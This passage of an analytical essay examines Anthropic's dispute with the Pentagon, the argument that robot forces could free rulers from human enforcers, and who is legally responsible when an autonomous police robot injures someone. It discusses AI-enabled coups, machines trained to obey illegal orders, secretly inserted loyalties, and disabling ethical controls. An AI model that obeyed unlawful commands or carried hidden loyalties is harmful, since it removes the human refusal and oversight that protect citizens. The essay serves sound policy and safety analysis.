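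Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe or abusive. The developer also knows better than most buyers where its software fails. An arms manufacturer that warned against firing a gun in extreme cold would not be taking over military policy, and the army could buy a different gun. Lin similarly wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but could not use national security as a pretext to punish a critic.

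The two principles conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. Elected officials can decide what the military does, and a company can decide what it sells. The government's argument fully justifies ending the contract. It also gives some reason to keep Claude out of contractors' defence work, where the software could also fail in battle. It does not justify Trump's order to every federal agency, because a department that uses a chatbot to draft letters doesn't depend on it in battle.

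### A company's refusal and a soldier's

Anthropic withheld something the government wanted, as soldiers and police have sometimes done. Its refusal had much less effect because the government could use other suppliers. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the move to those suppliers was about two-thirds complete by June, and OpenAI's and Google's models were going onto classified networks with little disruption. Michael had reason to play down the difficulty, but the Pentagon clearly found companies willing to take Anthropic's place. China's General Xu was in a similar position in 1989, when his superiors sent his army into Beijing without him.

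A made-up example shows why a government can get around suppliers more easily than soldiers. Suppose four companies make suitable software and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing a particular use. The government needs only one of them, so it fails only if all four refuse, which has about a 6 percent chance of happening. Now suppose an operation needs 20 people in different jobs and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 64 percent. Both calculations assume that each company or person decides independently and that the government cannot quickly replace anyone. Real soldiers influence one another and commanders do find substitutes, but a government usually needs many soldiers to cooperate and only one supplier.

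The number of companies can also give a false impression of safety. Even if all four refused, the government could still use a model that its developer had released for anyone to download. Competition also makes a joint refusal less likely, because each company that drops out leaves a larger contract for the others.

A company also has to refuse much earlier than a soldier, and with less information. Anthropic ruled out two categories of use in a contract, before anyone gave an order. It could not see a crowd, or ask a commander what a flight was for as Colonel Kim did in Seoul. Without access to the models on classified networks, it would have struggled to tell whether the Pentagon was respecting its terms.

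Training a model to refuse certain requests partly solves the problem of timing, because the restriction takes effect when someone tries to use the software. But the model has only the information its users give it. An official who wanted to arrest protest organizers could ask for a list of people who attended several meetings, then ask separately for their addresses, and each request might look like ordinary police work. The reported failures with threat assessments suggest that restrictions broad enough to block disguised requests would also block legitimate ones.

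Part of Anthropic's objection may also weaken as software improves, because Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons rested largely on reliability. A soldier who refuses to fire on a peaceful crowd objects to the act itself. The company's exclusion of mass surveillance is closer to the soldier's refusal, because the surveillance could be abusive even if the software worked perfectly.

Anthropic's refusal stopped no operation, but it helped to start a debate in Congress. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Senator Chris Coons's office, presents his bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards. The lawsuits also put the Pentagon's demands and some of its internal reasoning on the public record. By contrast, a soldier who quietly delays an order may stop one operation without anyone hearing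 of it.

A supplier would have more power to stop an operation if the military could not work without it. Relying on that power would be a dangerous way to restrain a government, because the company could obstruct lawful decisions as easily as unlawful ones. In January 2025, South Korea's presidential guards obstructed a lawful decision by shielding President Yoon from arrest.

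## The argument that robots free rulers from their enforcers

A government that wants to use force on its own population needs enough willing soldiers and police, who are harder to replace than a software supplier. Several writers argue that robots could end this dependence by letting a ruler use force without having to persuade, pay or fear human enforcers. Parts of this argument already hold for machines that armies and police forces own, while others depend on AI far more capable than today's.

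### How the argument developed

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years". In a later version of the essay, she wrote that "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed", since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She made one exception for robot soldiers, which might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he liked. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes this passage.

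In 2012, Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, applied the idea to modern dictators. He listed leaders who lost power, or failed to seize it, because their troops would not fire on the people, including the Soviet plotters of 1991 and Serbia's Slobodan Milosevic. He then imagined Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones programmed to kill protest leaders, or to fire on any gathering of more than five people. Assad would have "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". Malinowski thought Assad's human troops must have a breaking point. They reached it only in December 2024, after more than a decade of war, when the army collapsed as rebels advanced.

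Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, explained in a 2016 post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva how a robot army would change a ruler's dealings with his supporters. She relied on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed to explain how leaders stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A democratic leader needs millions of voters and can reward them mainly with things everyone shares, such as roads and schools. A dictator may need only a few hundred officers and officials, whom he can reward with money, land or jobs.

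Enforcers receive such rewards because the ruler depends on them. Roff argues that machines don't have to be given pay or status. A ruler who could automate repression would owe his enforcers nothing, and he could frighten the rest of the coalition into supporting him instead of buying their support.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss security forces as part of a wider account of how states might stop needing their citizens. They identify two ways these forces restrain a government. First, a government cannot antagonize the forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Second, the forces can refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organizations. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both checks.

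*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the most far-reaching version of the argument. It argues that AI systems could replace soldiers and officials entirely, and that a leader could have them built to be loyal to him alone. He could then seize power without needing human supporters, even in an established democracy, and later replace any allies who had helped him. Forethought states that this requires AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can do a soldier's physical work.

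Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given similar warnings. According to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026), he contrasted a drone army with human soldiers, who can question unlawful commands. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his concern that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

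The argument has six premises:

1. A ruler who governs by force needs people to apply it.
2. Those people limit the ruler, because they can refuse orders, overthrow him or charge for their loyalty.
3. Machines can do enough of their work to replace most or all of them.
4. The machines obey whoever commands them.
5. The people who build, repair and supply the machines cannot restrain the ruler as soldiers and police did.
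6. A ruler with enough force does not need the population's cooperation.

If all six premises are true, a government can enforce its will without the consent of any enforcer. Much less is needed to support the weaker conclusion that a ruler may depend on far fewer people and may find it easier to keep them obedient.

### How much enforcers limit a ruler now

Every government so far has needed enforcers and, as the guardianship dilemma suggests, has had to pay for their loyalty. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes this pay as "efficiency wages". These are higher than a soldier could earn elsewhere, so he has something to lose by being disloyal. They make repression more expensive even if no soldier ever refuses an order.

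Refusal by enforcers is a less dependable limit on rulers. Malinowski's list includes Tunisia's Ben Ali, but the story that his army chief refused orders is false. In Beijing and Myanmar, units fired even though some of their members refused.

Robots would therefore make the most difference to a ruler whose forces might not obey. A ruler whose soldiers already shoot when told to would save on pay and casualties but gain little new power. Some rulers, including Bahrain's, have found human enforcers with few ties to the population. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about weapons and popular power, compares autonomous weapons with the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control.

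### How many people a robot force needs

Today's machines can do only part of an enforcer's job. Software already saves a lot of labour in watching people and deciding whom to look for. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six deployed AI systems, including Israel's Lavender and Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States. They found features that expand a government's capacity to coerce in both democracies and autocracies, and they found that users often failed to oversee the systems properly.

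Remotely operated weapons can also kill or disperse people, but somebody still has to handcuff a suspect, search a house or guard a prison. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes the attack at Lyptsi as ending with a defensive perimeter and no Ukrainian on the battlefield, but even that attack needed infantry to occupy the position.

For the work that machines can do, a simple formula gives the number of people behind them:

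H = Ns/k + mN + c

H is the total number of people, N is the number of machines on duty around the clock, and s is the number of shifts needed to cover the week. With four shifts, each person works 42 of the week's 168 hours. One operator handles k machines at a time, each machine needs m maintainers, and c is the number of commanders. The illustrative figures below assume 1,000 machines, four shifts, one maintainer for every two machines and 20 commanders.

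| | One machine per operator | Twenty machines per operator | No operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 4,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Maintainers | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Commanders | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 4,520 | 720 | 520 |
| Operators who can withhold a shot | 4,000 | 200 | 0 |

If each robot replaces one officer on duty, a human force doing the same work would need 4,000 officers and 20 commanders. A robot force with one operator per machine would need 500 more people than that. The robots might protect officers, but they would not reduce the number of people the ruler relies on.

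Most of the reduction in staff comes from having each operator control more machines. Moving from one machine per operator to twenty removes 3,800 people, while removing the remaining operators cuts only 200 more. A government could therefore get most of the reduction without any weapon that chooses its own targets. But those last 200 people are the only ones in the example who can refuse a particular shot, so full autonomy has a much larger effect on the possibility of refusal than on staffing.

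No police force or army is known to run armed robots at twenty to one. American regulators let some police pilots oversee up to four drones, which carry cameras, not weapons. At four to one, the example needs 1,520 people.

The number of maintainers is just as uncertain. The attack at Lyptsi used about two people per machine besides its pilot. With two maintainers per machine, the example needs 2,220 people at twenty to one and 2,020 with no operators. Each operator would have to handle two machines for the total to match the size of the human force. Routine patrols might need less support than that attack did, but the formula leaves out programmers, factory workers and everyone who deals with prisoners.

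### A few operators under guard

The most realistic version of the argument is in a reader's comment under Roff's post on Duck of Minerva. The commenter supposed that riot-control robots would still need a lot of remote human supervision, but that there could be fewer operators than there are riot police, and superiors could use digital records to watch them closely. The operators could also be unarmed and work in a small number of places, where a few armed loyalists could manage many of them. The commenter said this would shrink the ruler's "selectorate", although Bueno de Mesquita's term for the group that would shrink is the "winning coalition".

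In the example with twenty machines per operator, only 50 operators are on duty at a time. With one guard for every five operators, there would be ten guards on each shift and 40 in all, which brings the total to 760. The ruler would have to be sure of 40 guards and 200 operators instead of 4,000 officers.

A smaller group of operators is not automatically less likely to refuse orders. If one operator in twenty declines to fire, about 5 percent of the machines stand idle whether there are 4,000 operators or 200. A smaller group does help the ruler, because he can choose its members more carefully and pay them more. He could keep only the most loyal 5 percent of his old force, pay them five times as much and still cut the total wage bill for operators by three-quarters.

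Relying on so few operators also carries a risk for the ruler. Each operator who refuses idles twenty machines, and fifty people in one building can see what their colleagues are doing, so a refusal might spread quickly. The guards are there to prevent this, but they are enforcers too and could change sides.

The remote guns on the Gaza fence and the flight records of police drones show that much of this arrangement is already possible. The missing part is armed robots reliable enough that one person could supervise many of them among civilians.

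### Whether the machines would obey

A remotely operated gun cannot refuse an order. According to Forethought, developers design today's military AI to follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for complying with the law. Present machines are obedient in this narrow sense, but they obey whoever has access to the controls, who may not be the legitimate ruler.

*Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* is a defence of autonomous weapons by Bogosian, a former artillery soldier. In reply, a reader described a leader who loses an election, refuses to leave and still holds the command codes for a powerful robot army. The reader wrote that the robots would remove the human guards who came to escort him out of the building.

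Bogosian argued that a machine capable of complex reasoning would probably resist strange and apparently unlawful orders as much as a human soldier would. Another reader answered that many specialized machines could together do an army's work without any of them having general intelligence. This is a good reply because human institutions also combine narrow jobs. Even a highly intelligent machine might accept unlawful orders if its developers had trained it to do so. Malinowski warned in 2012 that unscrupulous governments could switch off whatever ethical controls engineers had built in.

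Forethought expects developers to face pressure to make AI systems follow the law, and it does not assume the systems will be blindly loyal to leaders. In its example, a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders but do not settle which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Forethought also considers a developer secretly training systems to serve someone outside the chain of command, but says that inserting such a loyalty undetected would be very difficult with current technology.

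*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that authoritarian governments will find autonomous technologies unpredictable and hard to align with their values, and argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. A ruler may not care whether his robots feel loyal as long as they do what he wants, but he would care a great deal if they were unpredictable. Simple machines follow commands reliably but can do little of an enforcer's work, while a machine flexible enough to do all of it would be harder to test in every situation. The strongest version of the argument that robots free rulers from their enforcers requires machines that are both very capable and completely controllable.

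Robots can also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 5 percent chance of deserting, independently of the others. The ruler will lose about 50 soldiers and almost never more than 80. Suppose instead that 1,000 robots run the same software, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that disables all of them. The average loss is still 50, but the ruler has a one in twenty chance of losing all 1,000. Real mutinies spread, so a ruler could also lose most of a human army, though rarely all of it at once. Forethought treats shared flaws as a danger to the public as well, since an attacker might take control of the robots instead of disabling them.

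### The people who remain

In the staffing example, 500 maintainers remain after the last operator has gone. Their ability to strike seems to give them much of the power that soldiers used to have, though a strike works more slowly than a refusal to fire. The robot machine gun that held a position in Ukraine reportedly needed servicing every 48 hours. If all 1,000 machines in the example needed servicing that often, at evenly staggered times, and all the maintainers stopped work at once, half the machines would still be running after 24 hours. A strike would have been too late to affect the few hours of martial law in Seoul, but no ruler could govern for months with machines that nobody repaired.

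Maintainers also know less about what they are helping to do than a soldier facing a crowd does. A mechanic who replaces a drone's battery may not know whether the drone will film a flood or attack a march. He may find out afterward from the news, and then have to persuade his colleagues to stop work.

Rulers may depend more on engineers and suppliers. Severini, a doctoral student in government, argues that desertion and mutiny are "solved problems when robots predominate", but that the power to withhold force then moves to the firms that make the robots. He gives the example of Elon Musk, who denied Ukraine his Starlink satellite network in Crimean waters. During the recent war with Iran, Musk's company SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription American drones needed, and the cost of each drone doubled.

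Selectorate theory helps to explain why the engineers who maintain a ruler's robots can be expensive. A dictator's supporters stay loyal partly because a new ruler might have no place for them. Suppose he needs 100 supporters and 10,000 people could do the job. If his successor picks at random, a supporter who helps to overthrow him has about a 1 percent chance of a place under the new ruler. If only 200 people in the country can maintain the robots' command software and the ruler needs 100 of them, the chance is 50 percent. Those engineers have less to lose by changing sides, so the ruler has to pay them more.

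A ruler could try to avoid this by seizing the company. Severini thinks nationalization would often fail, because a defence firm's value lies in its ability to keep inventing things, and its best staff could leave for a competitor. This argument is strong for a government in a technological race with a foreign enemy, but it applies less to a ruler who only wants to control unarmed crowds with robots he already owns. Engineers also can't easily leave a country that closes its borders.

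Dependence on firms does not necessarily protect citizens either. SpaceX's dispute with the Pentagon was about price, and a government can settle such a dispute with money. When Anthropic objected to how the government might use its product, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Severini himself expects the new arrangement to favour companies and leave ordinary people with less influence over the state.

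Forethought answers the whole objection by arguing that AI workers could eventually replace the strikers, including those who repair the machines. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run now and might cost less than $1 after mass production. But to replace the strikers, cheap robots would also need to diagnose unfamiliar faults, make spare parts and keep the factories and power stations going. So for present machines, the claim that the remaining people cannot restrain a ruler is true at most for a short crisis.

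### Force and cooperation

A ruler with an obedient robot army would still need the country to function. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even basic tasks such as collecting taxes and keeping order depend on widespread voluntary compliance. A robot soldier, for example, cannot make an accountant reveal income that the government doesn't know about.

Roff considered a similar objection, that leaders need large bureaucracies whose staff want something in return for their support. She agreed that this has been true so far, but replied that no ruler has yet had a system of repression without fickle humans in it. She also conceded that constant surveillance and terror might provoke an uprising. She claimed only that some rulers might survive, depending on their technology and their access to foreign aid or natural resources. If one succeeded, others could follow the same approach.

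In his slides *Democracy and Robots*, the political scientist Gartzke (2020) explains why the source of a country's wealth affects whether its government represses people. In one of his models, a government represses people when doing so costs less than the wealth it can take from them. Automation lowers that cost, both at home and in occupied territory. But he makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks governments have to encourage with rewards.

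For example, suppose a government could take 100 units of wealth a year from a mining province by force. If soldiers cost 120 units a year, the government does better to bargain with the inhabitants. If robots do the same job for 60, repression is profitable. But if the province's main industry is software, and frightened or resentful programmers produce only 40 units that the government can take, repression loses money even with robots.

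Some states already depend little on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can use it to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. A robot force would suit these governments more than others. If AI later did most of a country's work, the government could tax the machines' output instead, so the exception for knowledge workers would also disappear.

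In a discussion below *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one commenter argued that no practical number of robots could protect even mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Another replied that popular support would matter less once robots could secure the resources needed to make more robots. A third pointed out that the disagreement depends on how much violence the ruler would use. A government that wants the inhabitants to keep working has to limit its violence, which gives them some power over it, but a government that has no use for them doesn't face this constraint.

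With today's machines, most governments therefore still depend on cooperation. Force alone comes closest to being enough for a resource-rich government that needs few of its people and is willing to kill many of them.

### The case that robots would use less force

Robot enforcers might also be less violent than human ones. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that machines could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure that a person is armed. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that some people go further and see a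 moral obligation to allow such weapons, because restricting weapons that kill fewer innocent people would lead to more deaths.

Such a machine would need to understand people much better than current machines do. Malinowski asked whether a robot could recognize surrender, show mercy, or tell civilians from fighters where civilians often carry guns. When Russian soldiers in Ukraine held up a written offer to surrender, a human operator had to understand it. Malinowski expected machines that can kill on their own to arrive well before machines that can make these judgments.

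Arkin's argument is strongest for violence that soldiers commit against orders or in panic. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot a driver who brakes too late, while a robot that can risk waiting may hold its fire. The argument is much weaker for violence that the government wants. Soldiers on the way to Tiananmen Square fired on people while carrying out an order to clear the streets, and calmer troops could have done the same.

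An ethical governor would help in such a case only if it blocked unlawful attacks no matter who ordered them. A ruler could then no longer count on the robot's perfect obedience, as the argument assumes he can. But the ruler might also decide what the software treats as lawful. If he declared every gathering of more than five people an armed rebellion, the governor might allow the attack that Malinowski feared.

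A ruler may also want his robots to use restraint. The commenter on Duck of Minerva noted that police who don't have to protect themselves could use more non-lethal force, and so suppress protests without creating powerful symbols. A photograph of a dead student, for example, can bring thousands more people onto the streets. By avoiding such deaths, robots could save lives but also make protests easier to forget and easier for a government to ignore.

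## Who answers for force used by a machine

However carefully police use robots, a machine will sometimes hurt the wrong person. In Dallas it was easy to tell who was responsible for the robot's bomb, because officers chose the target and the police chief approved the plan. Responsibility is harder to establish when software chooses the target, because the people who built, bought, deployed and supervised the machine may all have done their jobs properly.

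### One injury at a protest

Suppose a city's police send four wheeled robots to a protest. Each has a launcher for sponge-tipped bullets and software meant to detect people about to attack someone. When the software flags someone, it alerts an operator in a control room, who watches all four robots and has two seconds to press a stop button before the robot fires. A woman walking past the protest raises her metal cane to wave to a friend. The software classifies the cane as a weapon, and the robot shoots her in the face, costing her an eye.

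A machine could plausibly use force against someone by mistake. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that software could confuse a shiny cane with a gun. It also describes a test in which an AI model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs move forward. When the model was given extra data, it only became more certain.

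In this case a human is on the loop, but nobody chose the woman as a target. Under American law, what she has to prove depends on whom she accuses.

| Defendant | What would make them liable | Evidence that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Saw that she was no threat, had time to stop the shot and let it happen | Which screen he was watching |
| Supervisor of the control room | Knew that one person could not watch four robots and changed nothing | Staffing plans and operators' complaints |
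| Commander who sent the robots | Knew of similar mistakes and used automatic fire anyway | Reports of earlier false alerts |
| Manufacturer | Sold a defective product or failed to warn of a danger | Test results for canes and wheelchairs |
| City | Adopted a policy that caused a violation of her rights | The rules it approved for the robots |

To convict the operator of a crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove at least recklessness or gross negligence. The operator had four robots to watch and may not have been looking at the right screen. Even if he was, he had two seconds to notice the alert, recognize a cane and press the button.

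The woman could also sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their constitutional rights. For an ordinary excessive-force claim, she would have to show that the police seized her. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court said that a seizure requires "means intentionally applied" to stop someone, and it counted a driver's fatal crash into a police roadblock as a seizure. A robot that police deploy to stop attackers resembles that roadblock, except that officers set up the roadblock to stop that driver, and nobody intended the robot to stop this woman.

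The supervisor and commander are not liable under Section 1983 just because they were in charge, so the plaintiff would have to show what each did wrong. Individual officers also have qualified immunity unless earlier law clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and there may be few earlier rulings on a new kind of machine.

The manufacturer might have to pay even if nobody there was careless, because American product liability law makes sellers liable for some defects regardless of fault. If the robot worked as designed, many courts would ask whether a safer design was feasible, such as one that made the robot wait for the operator's approval.

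Military suppliers have more protection. According to Human Rights Watch, they can avoid liability for a design defect if the federal government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that only it knew about. They also owe no duty of care to people whom American forces attack in authorized combat. Neither rule clearly covers a company that sells robots to a city.

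The city may be the easiest defendant to hold liable. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A written rule allowing a machine to fire automatically would be such a policy. Under California's law on military-style police equipment, the rule might be an ordinance. The plaintiff would still have to prove that it violated her constitutional rights.

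### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A lawsuit usually requires someone who did something wrong, but when a machine uses force, there may be no such person. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

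Sparrow argued that it might be unfair to blame anyone for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices they could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, just as an artillery officer accepts that shells may miss. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be blamed for a decision the machine made. Punishing the machine makes no sense either, unless it can suffer in a way people would find morally serious.

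Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but are too young to bear the blame. He held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin. He concluded that it would be unethical to use weapons if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.

Sparrow's argument depends on how much autonomy a weapon has. He accepted that existing weapons were still comparable to artillery, and that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for some time. He expected armies to drop that requirement eventually, because combat would become too fast and enemies would attack the radio links. Jamming in Ukraine has since borne out his point about radio links. The protest robot shot an innocent woman because it misclassified a cane,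 not because it decided to shoot someone innocent. Its makers could have tested it with canes, so her injury is closer to one from a stray shell than to the bombing Sparrow describes.

### Accepting the risk and paying for the harm

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), Oimann (2023) reviewed the replies to Sparrow and separated easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone programs or uses a machine to commit a crime, and that person is responsible. In a hard case, the machine causes harm even though no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Only hard cases can leave a responsibility gap, the moral form of an accountability gap.

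One reply is that whoever deploys the machine takes on the risk. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed this into a condition for using autonomous weapons. According to the summary in Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), an army may use such a weapon only if a person accepts responsibility in advance for what it does. They call this a moral gambit, because the person hopes nothing will go wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since the person knew the risk and chose it, but an officer whose superior orders him to sign has not really made a choice.

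Another reply is to make the state compensate injured people regardless of who was at fault. Guaranteed compensation might be worth more to the woman with the cane than a failed prosecution. Oimann objects that money doesn't satisfy people's wish to see a guilty person punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls this unmet wish a "retribution gap". Compensation may also do little to change a government's behaviour. If robots save a city $5 million a year and injuries cost it $1 million, officials have a financial reason to keep using them.

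Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, philosophers whose work Oimann discusses, argue that some harms are accidents. Engineers design a bridge to a standard that sets the conditions it must withstand. If it collapses in those conditions, someone is responsible, but if a once-in-a-century storm beyond the standard destroys it, perhaps nobody is. On this view, if the standard for police robots required them to distinguish canes from weapons in daylight, someone would have to answer for the woman's injury.

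Setting an acceptable failure rate is sensible for bridges but works less well for police robots. Officials who set the standard for a bridge may have to drive over it themselves, but those who decide how often a robot may shoot the wrong protester seldom face that risk, and they may want protests to be smaller.

A further reply is that human soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody answers. This is true, but it is a reason to investigate those deaths better and doesn't justify accepting more of them.

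### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can already convict a military commander for crimes committed by subordinates. The commander must have had control over them, known or had reason to know that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. Under the United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, governments must similarly hold superior police officers responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officers under them were using unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop or report it.

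Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines. Oimann notes that most courts treat it as liability for failing to act on subordinates' crimes, and a machine without intentions arguably cannot commit a crime. It also cannot be punished. Commanders train their soldiers, but other people largely determine how a machine's software behaves. Human Rights Watch adds that an operator often cannot foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, and so cannot prevent it.

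The argument that a commander could not have foreseen a machine's mistake is strongest for the first mistake. If the robots had already shot two people carrying canes and the commander sent them out again unchanged, he could hardly call a third shooting unforeseeable, and he could have prevented it by turning off automatic fire. A prosecutor might not even need command responsibility, because sending out a machine with a known dangerous fault could itself be a reckless act by the commander. Command responsibility also still applies to the acts of people around the machine, such as when a superior looks on while a technician deliberately removes a safety limit.

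### The moral crumple zone

If the commander is hard to convict, the blame may fall on the operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system he barely controls, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to recover control. American news reports concentrated on the pilots and gave less attention to Airbus, the plane's maker. Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

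In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, since there was evidence that she had been watching a video. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for hours and then taking over in an instant, which humans are bad at.

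Elish studied public blame, not legal liability, and she does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians, who had no way to know that anything was wrong. The public learned of the accidents only after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they had a little control and the accident was sudden and public.

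The protest robot's operator meets both conditions. The stop button makes him appear to be in control, and bystanders would probably film the shooting. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds approving each of Lavender's names could likewise take the blame for a wrongful strike. People may blame an operator while those with more control avoid scrutiny, whereas Sparrow feared that there would be nobody to blame.

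### Broken and shortened chains of command

The shooting at the protest is an example of a broken chain of command. Orders passed from the commander to the control room, but nobody at any level chose the woman as a target. A broken chain makes it hard to find a guilty person afterwards.

A leader can also give orders directly to a machine, with no officer in between. Suppose a president enters the names of ten opposition politicians into a system that sends armed robots to seize them. The president clearly chose the targets. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long had doctrines for people who direct others to do wrong. These doctrines should be easier to apply to someone who uses an obedient machine, since no other person's decision intervenes.

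A shortened chain of command leaves no officer who can refuse the order, delay it, ask for it in writing or testify about it later. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who held his troops back from South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, later testified at President Yoon's impeachment trial about the order to bring lawmakers out. If a president had used robots instead, the only record of the order would be a computer log in a system that his own government ran.

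A short chain of command can still leave a gap in responsibility. If a president ordered robots to clear a square and the software chose whom to shoot, he would be responsible for the order, but nobody would have chosen the individual victims. Closing that gap would help the victims' families, but it would do little to restrain a president whom no court could hold accountable.

### Rules for policing and rules for war

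Whether a shot is lawful depends partly on whether the state is policing or fighting a war. Police may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and their force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who are not threatening anyone at that moment. They must distinguish fighters from civilians, and proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A robot that followed the rules of war could therefore still act unlawfully in police work.

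Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate several human rights, including these four:

- *Life.* Software cannot reliably judge from a person's tone or expression whether force is necessary, or talk someone into putting down a weapon.
- *Peaceful assembly.* Protests often mix peaceful and violent people, and some peaceful protesters wear helmets or carry mock weapons. Fear of the machines could also keep people at home.
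- *Privacy.* Developers would probably need mass surveillance to train and test the software.
- *Remedy.* States must investigate abuses, prosecute serious ones and compensate victims, which is difficult if nobody can explain or answer for what the machine did.

The organization, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, makes predictions about technology that are less secure than its account of the law. Software might one day distinguish canes from guns better than a frightened officer does. The claim about privacy is also too broad, because a company could train software to recognize weapons by paying actors to carry them. Neither point weakens the argument about remedy. *Humanity at the Crossroads* (Ali and Ramamurthy, 2025) lists the duty to hold officials responsible among the conditions for lawful deadly force. On that view, an accountability gap would count against using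 a robot to kill even if the robot rarely made mistakes.

International bodies have been especially strict about protests. In 2016 two UN experts said that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. That year the UN human rights chief recommended the same ban for less-lethal weapons. The protest robot would fail the 2016 test, because the operator could stop a shot but did not order it. But an American court would be unlikely to enforce that test, because the United States ratified the treaty on the basis that its rights have no direct effect in domestic courts.

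### Domination without killing

A robot can also give a government power over people without hurting anyone. In *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, Blanchard argues that people debate autonomous weapons within a "killing paradigm", treating death as the standard harm and understanding other harms in relation to it. He wants more research on goods such as freedom from domination, which political theorists often understand as freedom from power one cannot contest.

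Suppose the robots at the protest never fire, but they block a street and warn people to turn back. A resident could tell a police officer that she lives there, ask for the officer's name or demand to speak to a superior. If the robot only repeats its warning, she has to go home another way or risk being shot. A count of deaths and wounds would not include what happened to her.

Human officers can dominate people too, particularly where nobody investigates complaints. Residents stopped by a robot might be freer than those stopped by an officer who refuses to listen, if the robot has a loudspeaker connecting them to a person who could let them through. Domination therefore depends less on whether a machine blocks the street than on whether someone with authority has to hear an objection and can act on it.

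### Who controls the recordings

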